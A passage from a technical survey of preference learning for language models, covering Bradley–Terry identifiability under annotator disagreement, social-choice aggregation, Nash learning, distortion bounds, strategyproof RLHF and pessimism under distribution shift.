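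Bradley–Terry reproduces these labels perfectly, because with only two responses there is no chain of odds to violate. A good fit to the comparisons is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks average utility. Another example from Shirali and colleagues makes the same point with three responses. One third of people strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. If they choose as Bradley and Terry suppose, the pooled probabilities fit a single reward exactly, and it ranks medium first although its average utility is lowest. (The fitted advantage is only 0.013, against an average disadvantage of 0.33, so a trained policy would hardly favour medium summaries. It would also hardly favour the better ones.)

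### What random choices reveal

People in the 80/20 example choose with perfect consistency, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer one option. Suppose instead that they choose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same utilities. The majority then picks a 52.5% of the time and the minority picks it 26.9% of the time, which gives a pooled probability of 47.4%. The fitted gap is now 0.105 in favour of b, close to the true gap of 0.12. In this example, we can infer the strength of preferences only because people choose inconsistently, which annotation projects try to prevent.

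This works because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging utility gaps. The curve flattens for larger gaps, and the pooled win rate no longer determines the average gap. For example, suppose a beats b 60% of the time among two equally common types of annotator. The first type could prefer a by 5 and the second prefer b by 1.34, for an average gap of 1.83. Or the first could prefer a by 50 and the second prefer b by 1.39, for an average of 24.3. The win rate can be the same in both cases because annotators who prefer a by 5 already choose it more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference barely raises that rate.

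Procaccia and colleagues prove the general result for two Bradley–Terry annotators and unlimited anonymous data. For any algorithm and any error, some pair of annotators has average rewards that differ from the algorithm's output by more than that error. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier shown that pooled comparisons cannot identify even the ranking by average utility when people choose consistently, and Shirali and colleagues extend this to any continuous model of random choice.

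These theorems rule out a method that works for every population, but estimation could still succeed for many populations or under further assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues note that their result is compatible with earlier work in which a large enough set of alternatives makes a mixture identifiable. In a simulation by Shirali and colleagues, three types of annotator preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and an ordinary reward model trained on their pooled labels still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. We can't tell from a real dataset's pooled labels whether its disputed pairs resemble that majority or the remaining tenth.

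### Three explanations for the same 80%

The earlier examples of 73% agreement showed that anonymous labels can make a lasting split look like noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which explanations such labels leave open, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They imagine that each annotator, when shown a pair, prefers a, prefers b, or has no preference, and that a forced choice turns the third state into a fair coin flip. Code the three states as +1, −1 and 0. Three quantities then describe a pair:

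- μ, the average answer over the population, which is the share choosing a minus the share choosing b;
- τ, the variance between annotators in their own average answers, which measures persistent disagreement;
- α, the probability that an annotator has no preference.

Pooled labels identify μ, which is 0.6 when a wins 80% of the time. The other two can take any values that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

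For μ = 0.6, α can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and τ can be as high as 0.64 − α. People without a preference contribute nothing to μ, so there must be enough people with one to produce the observed majority. Persistent disagreement is greatest when each person who has a preference reports the same one every time.

Three corners of this region correspond to familiar explanations. In the first, 80% of people always choose a and 20% always choose b, as in the example above. In the second, everyone chooses a with probability 0.8. In the third, 60% firmly prefer a and 40% have no preference, so half of that 40% choose a by chance.

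| Explanation | No preference, α | Persistent disagreement, τ | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 80/20 split | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Everyone alike but noisy | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 60% firm, 40% indifferent | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

A developer might collect more labels, consider separate models or treat the pair as nearly a tie, depending on the situation. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous labels to tell two such situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Having more people label each pair does not help, because their labels are independent draws with the same average and so identify only μ. Four annotators label each pair in MultiPref, but their labels on one pair alone still cannot distinguish the three cases.

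Asking the same person twice can separate them. Two different people give opposite answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One person asked twice does so with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, since a stable preference makes the two answers agree more often. Subtracting gives

disagreement between people − disagreement of one person with himself = τ/2.

In the table, the differences are 0.32, 0 and 0.12, which are half of 0.64, 0 and 0.24. The identity can also be applied to the 73% agreement rate that early RLHF papers reported. If annotators also agreed with themselves 73% of the time, none of the disagreement would be persistent. If they agreed with themselves 90% of the time, the difference would be 17 percentage points and τ would average 0.34.

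Repeated labels do not identify α. They would look exactly like those from the second case if everyone were alike, with a 60% chance of preferring a and a 40% chance of having no preference on any given occasion. An option to abstain reveals α directly but not τ, so a developer needs both that option and repeated labels. The identity also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their stable preference is fixed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, noise will look like a persistent preference, and if they change their minds between answers, a real preference will look like noise.

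Saravanan and colleagues test the theory only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. With 512 anonymous labels for each pair, rules that used only those labels did little better than chance at choosing among the three responses to disagreement. Adding up to 64 repeated labels and 64 labels with an abstention option made the choice reliable. These experiments check the algebra and give some idea of sample sizes, but they don't test whether annotators behave as the model assumes.

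The paper's formal guarantee requires far more labels than its simulations do. For 95% confidence on a single pair whose τ and α are at least 0.13 away from the thresholds for action, it requires about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,100 repeated ones and 570 with abstentions. Collecting these for every pair is impractical. Estimating the average over a dataset takes far fewer labels. Repeating one annotator's label on each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would estimate the rate of self-disagreement to within about 2.5 percentage points, which would at least show how much of the disagreement is worth modelling.

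### Labels that identify more

Knowing that a minority consistently prefers b still doesn't reveal how strongly. Shirali and colleagues show how two labels from the same person can help with this when people choose as Bradley and Terry suppose. Let Δ be the average utility gap on a pair and V its variance across people. The pooled probability is then approximately

σ(Δ) + ½σ''(Δ)·V,

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard fitting ignores the second term. For positive Δ this term is negative, so disagreement about the size of the gap pulls the pooled probability towards one half, and the fitted gap is smaller than the average gap.

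Estimating V requires knowing which labels came from the same person. The probability that one person chooses a response twice, minus the square of the probability of choosing it once, is the variance of people's choice probabilities, which equals τ/4 in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues. Dividing this variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope converts it into a variance of utility gaps. Annotators don't have to see the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on different pairs labelled by one person and use it to predict what would happen on a repeat, so a dataset needs only identifiers that link each person's labels. They describe the correction as approximate, and it becomes unreliable where people's utility gaps are large, which is also where it is most needed.

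If one representative of every type of person labels every pair, we can recover the average utility gap exactly by keeping only the pairs on which they all agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of everyone choosing a rather than everyone choosing b are the product of the individual odds, so the logarithm of these odds is the sum of the individual utility gaps. Suppose one person prefers a by 2 and another prefers b by 1. Both choose a 23.7% of the time and both choose b 8.7% of the time. The ratio is e, so the sum of the gaps is 1 and the average is 0.5, which is correct. Pooling the same labels gives a gap of 0.30.

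Training only on unanimous labels leaves two thirds of the labelled pairs unused, and this share grows with the number of annotator types. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every method that trains the policy directly on such labels, as DPO does, must discard the disagreements to converge on the right answer. Fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards avoids this but requires more models. In the simulation with text lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulated annotators answered each question repeatedly until they were unanimous, which real annotators would probably not tolerate.

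Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose the simpler change of offering three responses instead of two. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If each person labels only one pair, the data may not identify how those weights vary across the population. For example, if half the population has weights η and the other half −η, every pair splits 50 to 50, whatever η is.

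Suppose the only feature is length, with values −1, 0 and 1 for a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of the people have a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. People split evenly on each pair of answers, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when they choose among all three, 44% pick the short answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one, whereas an indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. A choice among three shows that one person prefers the winner to both of the others, so it contains two linked comparisons, much as a repeated label does.

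The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper in econometrics. It proves that choices among at least three options identify the whole distribution of weights under four further conditions:

- people choose by the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry rule;
- the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails;
- the features vary freely around zero;
- people's weights are independent of the responses they see.

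The last condition fails if people write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because what they ask about is likely to reflect what they value. Whether the result extends beyond rewards that are linear in known features remains open. The result also assumes an unlimited number of people, so it does not show how many would be enough.

The alternative is to collect many pairs from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this identifies a person's weights only if that person compares at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features. A reward built on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would therefore need at least 4,096 comparisons from each person, while the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67. Methods that assume people differ along only a few dimensions need far fewer than 4,096.

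Chidambaram and colleagues had each simulated user make one choice between phrases describing personality. Two of the three groups of users had exactly opposite tastes. The method, which sorts users into groups while training a model for each, predicted both of these groups' preferences with 58.4% accuracy when trained on three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when trained on pairs. For the third group, three-way choices lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true groups known reached 71% to 77%, so the method fell well short of what the theorem shows is possible. Some of the improvement may also come from the fact that a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, even when everyone agrees.

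Some datasets already contain what is needed, because annotators for InstructGPT and Community Alignment judged at least four responses at a time. The usual training objective splits these judgements into pairs and discards the record that one person made them all. Keeping the rankings intact and releasing annotator identifiers would cost little compared with collecting new labels.

None of these remedies establishes a common unit of utility. Because comparisons identify only the product of β and the utility gap, setting β = 1 for everyone gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the same ambiguity arises when the noise varies between prompts. In the 80/20 example the annotators have no noise, and even a complete record of their choices between a and b would not show that the minority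 cares ten times as much. Numerical ratings would reveal something about intensity, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary regression on such utilities recovers their average. But that average is meaningful only if people use the scale in the same way, and PRISM's participants did not.

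## Choosing one model for people who disagree

Even a developer who knew everyone's utilities in a common unit would have to decide how to weigh one person's against another's. Suppose 60% of the people who ask a model about coping with grief are secular and 40% are religious. Response A is secular, C is religious, and B combines the two.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
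|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |

C has the highest average utility, a majority prefers A to either alternative, and B gives the most utility to whichever group is worse off. Giving A to secular people and C to religious people would raise the average to 0.76. More data wouldn't help us choose between these options, because the table already fully describes what people want.

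Average utility gives everyone's gains equal weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat a high average as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. In the table, C is the least useful answer for 60% of people and has the highest average only because the other 40% care more. Comparisons can't measure how much more they care, because they provide no common unit for different people's utilities.

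Majority preference needs no such unit, but it ignores how much people care, and here it leaves 40% of people with an answer worth nothing to them. Developers can adopt majority rule without intending to, because many clean their data by replacing the labels on each pair with the annotators' majority vote before fitting a reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that this changes the implied voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by a majority. In the previous section's example, 51% of people preferred a to both b and c, but the fitted reward ranked b first. A reward fitted to majority-vote labels would rank a first.

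A third target is the welfare of the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns separate rewards for clusters of annotators and trains one policy to maximise the lowest of them. This protects even a very small minority, but it also means that a tiny group with unusual tastes can determine what everybody gets. The method also depends on the level of each group's reward, which comparisons cannot identify. Adding 1 to all three of the religious group's values in the table changes no comparison and leaves C with the highest average, but the secular group then has the lower reward under every response, and the max-min choice moves from B to A. A developer could instead measure each group's loss relative to its own favourite and minimise the largest loss. C would then be the best single response, with a largest loss of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for B and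 1 for A.

### When majorities form a cycle

Majority preference sometimes gives no answer at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows:

- y₁, then y₂, then y₃;
- y₂, then y₃, then y₁;
- y₃, then y₁, then y₂.

Two of the three groups prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Each of these preferences therefore has probability 2/3, and whichever response the developer picks, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

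No reward function can agree with all of these majorities, because it would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁). The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, by symmetry, and predicts an even split on every pair. Training on that reward leaves the reference policy unchanged. But with a finite number of labels, sampling error would push one reward slightly above the others, and a policy with a small enough KL penalty would concentrate on that response.

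Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward satisfy r(y) > r(y') whenever more than half of people prefer y to y'. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, these preferences rank the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order meet the requirement. With a cycle, no scores can meet it, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another model of choice cannot help.

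When Liu, Long and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. For larger sets, they consider m ≥ 3 annotators who each rank n responses. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce model, each response has a fixed positive weight, and an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second from those left in the same way, and so on. A lower bound of the same form holds under this model if the weights stay within fixed limits as n grows.

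This theorem is less damaging to reward models than it may seem. Under the Luce model, the share of a large population that prefers response i to response j is w_i/(w_i + w_j), where the w's are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log w, so if the weights differ, the population as a whole has no cycles. Cycles appear in the theorem because a fixed panel of annotators votes on more and more responses, and a small panel's majorities often contradict one another by chance. The result is informative about panels like the four annotators who labelled each MultiPref pair, but it doesn't show that a whole population's preferences are cyclic. The 6% figure concerns whole populations, but it comes from random shares rather than people's opinions.

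A cycle somewhere in the set may also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so anyone who wants the majority's favourite can choose the fourth, called a Condorcet winner. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and as 1/n with any even number. Cycles are a problem only for someone who wants to follow majorities. Average utilities are numbers, so they always produce a ranking, though it can contain ties.

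### What Nash learning preserves

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, does without a reward function. It trains a network to predict the probability that people prefer one response to another, then has two policies compete, each trying to produce the preferred response. The aim is the policy that solves

max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π').

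The game is symmetric, so its solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. In practice, each policy's objective also includes a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy.

In the three-group cycle, the solution without a penalty gives each response a probability of 1/3. Against an opponent that always answers y₁, it wins 1/2 of the time with y₁, 1/3 with y₂ and 2/3 with y₃, an average of 1/2. For any uneven policy, some opponent wins more than half the time. For example, a policy that answered y₁ 60% of the time and each of the others 20% would lose 57% of the time to an opponent that always answered y₃.

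Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty goes to zero and with no ties, Nash learning mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They describe this as preserving minority preferences, which is generous. In the grief example, A beats both alternatives with 60% support, so Nash learning always answers A and the religious minority never gets the answer it prefers. Even when the policy mixes responses, its probabilities need not reflect the size of each group. If the three groups in the cycle make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the population, their favourites, y₁, y₂ and y₃, receive probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. The first and third groups are the same size, but the third sees its favourite three times as often. The paper also gives a cycle of four responses in which Nash learning never uses one of them.

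RLHF with a weak penalty gives minority preferences even less weight. Suppose 70% of people prefer y to y', so the fitted reward gap is log(7/3), and the reference policy produces both equally often. The trained policy's odds of producing y rather than y' are then (7/3)^(1/λ). It produces y 70% of the time at λ = 1, matching the population, but 84% at λ = 0.5 and 99.98% at λ = 0.1, even though the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. A reference policy that already favours y makes it worse. If the reference policy produces y 90% of the time, the trained policy does so 95% of the time even at λ = 1.

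Matching the population's shares also has drawbacks. If 70% of people prefer y and the policy answers y 70% of the time, people in the majority get their preferred answer 70% of the time and people in the minority 30%, which averages to 58% across the population. Always answering y would raise that average to 70%. On a question of fact, few people would want a model to give the wrong answer 30% of the time because 30% of annotators chose it.

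Nash learning also uses only the average win rate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that two policies can have the same average and very different tails. If half of users always prefer a policy to the alternative and the other half never do, it has the same average win rate as a policy that every user prefers half the time. The paper proposes objectives that also account for variance and worst-case outcomes.

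### How much average utility comparisons can lose

A developer who does want high average utility can ask how far a method trained on comparisons may fall short. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations, of

average utility of the best policy ÷ average utility of the method's policy,

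given unlimited comparisons. If training limits the KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy has to respect the same limit, and the maximum also runs over all reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost.

When each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

for every number of responses. This floor is (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as β grows. It is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53, at β = 5. Several comparisons per person could in principle help, but the same floor still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all others, including RLHF and Nash learning.

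The loss comes from the flattening of the logistic (sigmoid) curve described in the previous section. Suppose β = 5 and 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 95.2% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.02. The minority's preference is 50 times as strong, but it moves a person's choice probability only 20 times as far from one half (0.493 against 0.025). With these group sizes, the two effects cancel, and people split almost exactly evenly on every pair of responses. Nothing in the data indicates which response is special, so when there are many responses, a method will usually fail to choose it. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of each other response. If the curve were a straight line, an even split would imply equal average utilities.

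Nash learning reaches this floor exactly. The proof uses straight lines to bound the sigmoid. For utilities between 0 and 1,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β·[L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)],

where L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is the slope of the line from zero to the largest possible gap. Now draw x from the Nash policy and y from the best allowed policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side averages at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times that of the Nash policy, and L/ℓ is the floor. The argument works whatever the reference policy, the KL limit and the mix of pairs in the data.

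In this analysis, RLHF and DPO are equivalent, and both do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the floor, which is 6.4 at β = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in β (e^Ω(β)).

The construction behind the exponential result uses three responses, a, b and c. Take β = 5 again, and suppose that 97.5% of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while 2.5% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Average utility is 0.195 for a and 0.025 for b. If c appears in the data a thousand times as often as a or b, the rewards learned for a and b depend almost entirely on comparisons with c. Nearly everyone prefers c, but b beats it 3.1% of the time and a only 3.0%, so b gets the higher reward, even though a would win 71% of direct comparisons with b. Suppose also that c is so rare under the reference policy that the KL limit rules it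 out in practice. RLHF then selects b over a, although b has about an eighth of the average utility. At β = 10, a similar population can make a's average utility about 500 times b's.

RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if developers choose the two responses in each pair jointly instead of sampling them independently. Gölz and colleagues note that this result is also relevant to public leaderboards such as Arena's, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes and show highly ranked models more often.

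### How bad the typical case is

A worst-case ratio describes the least favourable population, and nobody has shown that real annotators resemble it. A larger ratio can also accompany a smaller loss. In the example behind the floor, the loss is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that 46% of people value the special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 54% value it at 0 and the others at 0.5. Comparisons again split evenly, and the average utility is 0.46 for the special response and 0.27 for the others. The ratio falls to 1.7, but the loss rises to 0.19. Ratios also depend on where zero lies. Adding the same positive amount to everybody's utilities would bring every ratio closer to 1 without changing any choice.

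In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential result for RLHF to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those of the reference policy. Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the one it responds to. They study RLHF with rewards clipped to exclude extreme values. In what they call a representative regime, its distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

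Because B is a logarithm, a response that is a million times more common in the data than under the reference policy requires a B of only about 14. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models trained by imitation, like its reference policy, so the mismatch between the two was probably modest. A developer who trains a new model on PRISM's comparisons, which come from 21 other models, has less reason to expect a modest mismatch. The exponential loss looks like a reason to monitor where comparisons come from, but a weak argument for abandoning RLHF.

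Agreement among users also reduces the possible loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares the average utility people would get from their individual favourites with the average they would get from the best single policy. If no allowed policy beats the trained one on average, the trained policy falls short of the best single policy by at most (L/ℓ − 1) times the difference between those two averages. Suppose individual favourites would average 0.90 and the best single policy 0.88. At β = 5, this bound guarantees that the trained policy achieves at least 0.85, whereas the worst-case ratio alone would guarantee only 0.35.

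They also measured distortion on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. At β = 4, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.27 in whichever of six groups fared worst. The theory guarantees at most 2.07 at that β, but only for the population as a whole. With perfectly consistent choices, for which the theory gives no guarantee, the distortion was 1.28. But the test left little room for high distortion, because even choosing a coffee at random had a distortion of only 1.12 in the worst-off group, and the KL limit kept every policy fairly close to random choice. The results are therefore weak evidence about long answers to contentious questions, where people may disagree much more.

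### Separate policies for separate groups

The random choice did better than Nash learning for the worst-off group. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Any single policy can face this trade-off, and the alternative is to give different users different responses. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, a policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of at most 1/2, while one that is given each user's type can achieve 1.

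Learning each person's preferences takes many comparisons, so Brodkey and colleagues propose a compromise based on groups that a developer names in advance, such as age bands or levels of expertise. The groups may overlap, so someone can be both young and an expert. Training separately on every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies and would leave little data for each. Their algorithm instead keeps a policy and a weight for each group. In each round, it mixes the policies of a new person's groups, collects one comparison from that person, and uses it to update those policies and their weights. The final policy is the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

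Every group then gets the Nash guarantee relative to its own best single policy, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data. Adding groups increases this error only slowly, because it depends on K only through its logarithm. In the coffee data, the worst group's distortion fell from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. In a second test, where a language model played sixteen personas and rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the worst group's distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07. The researchers call both studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data.

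Groups help only if membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the original floor applies to every group. The survey behind Community Alignment gives some reason for caution, since country explained little of the variation in people's choices. A more basic objection is that personal preference is the wrong standard for some requests. People can reasonably get different answers about grief or coffee, but if someone asks for help harming a neighbour, a model that served each user's preferences would ignore the neighbour's stake in the answer. Such requests need a common rule, and setting one means choosing again among averages, majorities and minorities.

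### Annotators with a stake in the result

All of these methods assume that annotators report their preferences honestly. Under Borda's rule, annotators can gain by misreporting, as in the earlier example where a majority pretended to prefer c to b. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem more generally, with k annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features and who may label pairs according to false weights. A method is strategyproof if honest labelling is best for each annotator, whatever the others do.

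MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises a cautious estimate of everyone's combined utility. With the second method, a single dishonest annotator can reduce average utility almost to zero, even when nearly the maximum was achievable, by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of annotators, even with unlimited labels. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose the rule follows one person, who values one response at 1 and another at 0.99, while everyone else values them at 0 and 1. The rule picks the first response, with an average utility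 of 1/k, although the second is worth at least 0.99 to everyone. If the rule can choose only between two fixed options, both may be nearly worthless.

These are again worst cases. They concern what an annotator could gain by answering dishonestly, and they give no evidence of how often anyone tries. Contractors paid by the hour may have little reason to do this. The risk is greater when feedback comes from the public or from organised groups that care how a model discusses them. Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical.

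Their remedy estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance given the uncertainty in those medians. An annotator whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. With d features and n labels per person, the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that each person's labels cover the responses of every possible policy. The chosen policy's average utility also approaches the highest possible as the numbers of annotators and labels increase.

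This guarantee assumes that a policy can set the average value of each feature independently of the others, but in real text more detail usually means more length. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If people's weights on a feature follow the earlier 80/20 example, with 0.1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, the median is positive but the mean is negative, so the method would push the feature in the direction that lowers average utility. The method also needs a lot of data, because one term in the bound on lost utility scales as k√(d/n). With InstructGPT's 40 annotators and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that term falls below 1 only after about 6.6 million labels per person, ignoring constants and the coverage factor.

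## Theory: learning when the trained model leaves the data

Most results in the last two sections assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite number, a reward estimate is reliable only for responses like those in the data, and training moves the policy towards other ones. This is one of four kinds of distribution shift that can separate the comparisons from the conditions in which people use the model:

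- Prompts change, because users ask about things that the training prompts left out.
- Responses change, because the trained policy writes differently from the models whose answers annotators judged.
- The people change, because users are not annotators.
- Preferences change over time, even among the same people.

Most of the theory concerns the shift in responses that training itself causes. The standard analysis assumes that prompts come from one fixed distribution, as Liu and colleagues do in their survey, and that a single, unchanging reward function represents everyone's preferences.

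### Features that hardly vary in the data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, η·φ(x, y), and that annotators choose as Bradley and Terry suppose. Take the difference in features between the two responses in each pair, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of these differences. If the features are uncorrelated and their differences average zero, Σ just lists each feature's variance. Provided that the pairs differ in every direction, the maximum-likelihood estimate η̂ satisfies

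√[(η̂ − η)ᵀΣ(η̂ − η)] ≤ C·√[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, C a constant, and γ a number that shrinks as the model allows larger rewards. The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward gap for pairs like those in the data. A large error in one weight barely affects it if the pairs hardly vary in that feature.

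Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, all near even odds, and two uncorrelated features whose differences have variances of 1 and 0.01. At even odds, each comparison adds information about a feature's weight equal to 0.25 times the squared difference in that feature. The totals are 2,500 for the first weight and 25 for the second. The standard errors are the reciprocals of their square roots, 0.02 and 0.2.

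The weaker estimate barely affects predictions on pairs like those in the data. The second feature typically differs by only 0.1 within a pair, so the error in its weight adds 0.02 to the error in the reward gap, the same as the first feature. Together, the two errors shift a predicted probability by less than one percentage point. But if a policy moves three units along the second feature, the reward error is about 0.6, enough to give a predicted win rate of 65% when the true rate is 50%.

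Reducing the second standard error to 0.02 would take a million comparisons of the same kind, or 10,000 between responses that typically differ by a full unit in the second feature. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who can choose what to label should pick pairs whose feature differences are poorly represented so far. They also show that splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, still leads to the right weights, but with a larger variance in big samples than keeping the rankings whole.

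Whether training would move a policy three units depends on the reference policy. If each pair consists of two independent responses from that policy, the second feature has a variance of only 0.005 across single responses. For a normally distributed feature, shifting its average by three units then costs a KL divergence of 3²/(2 × 0.005) = 900, which no ordinary penalty would permit. If the comparisons came from other models and the reference policy's own responses have a variance of 1, the same move costs 4.5, not much more than the 3.17 of best-of-64 sampling. The KL penalty therefore protects against reward errors only if the reference policy's responses resemble those in the data. (With heavy-tailed errors even that may not be enough, as the next section explains.)

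### Pessimism

Accurate estimates on the data do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four responses, picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose responses a, b and c have true utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and annotators compare a with b thousands of times but c with b only once. c wins that comparison half the time, and when it does, maximum likelihood gives c the highest reward the model allows, say 3. The policy then picks c instead of a and loses 1 unit of utility, so the expected loss is 0.5 however often annotators compare a with b. The average error over the dataset still tends to zero as those comparisons accumulate, because the share of pairs that include c also tends to zero.

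A KL penalty helps here if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference policy produces c once in 10,000 responses, and a and b equally often the rest of the time. After c wins by luck, the trained policy produces c about 1% of the time at λ = 0.5, but 81% of the time at λ = 0.2.

The more direct remedy is pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Let m(π) be the average features of the policy's responses, minus those of a baseline response. (Some baseline is needed because comparisons do not identify the level of the reward.) Zhu and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

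η̂·m(π) − w·√[m(π)ᵀΣ⁻¹m(π)],

where w sets the width of the confidence region around η̂. In the two-feature example, a margin of two standard errors corresponds to w = 0.04. A move of three units along the first feature then incurs a deduction of 0.12, and the same move along the second incurs 1.2. The policy will move along the second feature only if its estimated weight exceeds 0.4.

If the true weights lie inside the confidence region, the pessimistic score never overrates any policy relative to the baseline. This removes the overrating of the trained policy from the first section's bound on the loss, leaving only the underrating of the comparison policy, which is at most twice that policy's deduction. The loss is at most 0.24 if the best policy moves three units along the first feature, and at most 2.4 if it moves three units along the second. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method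 can improve on the worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

The confidence region limits the algorithm in practice. It's easy to compute when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They see InstructGPT's KL penalty as a rough substitute, and the three-response example shows how much the result then depends on λ.

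### Covering one policy or all of them

The pessimistic guarantee needs data about one policy, the one we want to compete with. A common definition says that a reference policy covers π with constant C if

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt and response.

Coverage of all policies requires the same C to work for every π, including one that always returns the least likely response. The reference policy must then give each response a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so C must be at least that large. For language models, coverage of all policies is therefore a mathematical benchmark that no dataset comes close to meeting.

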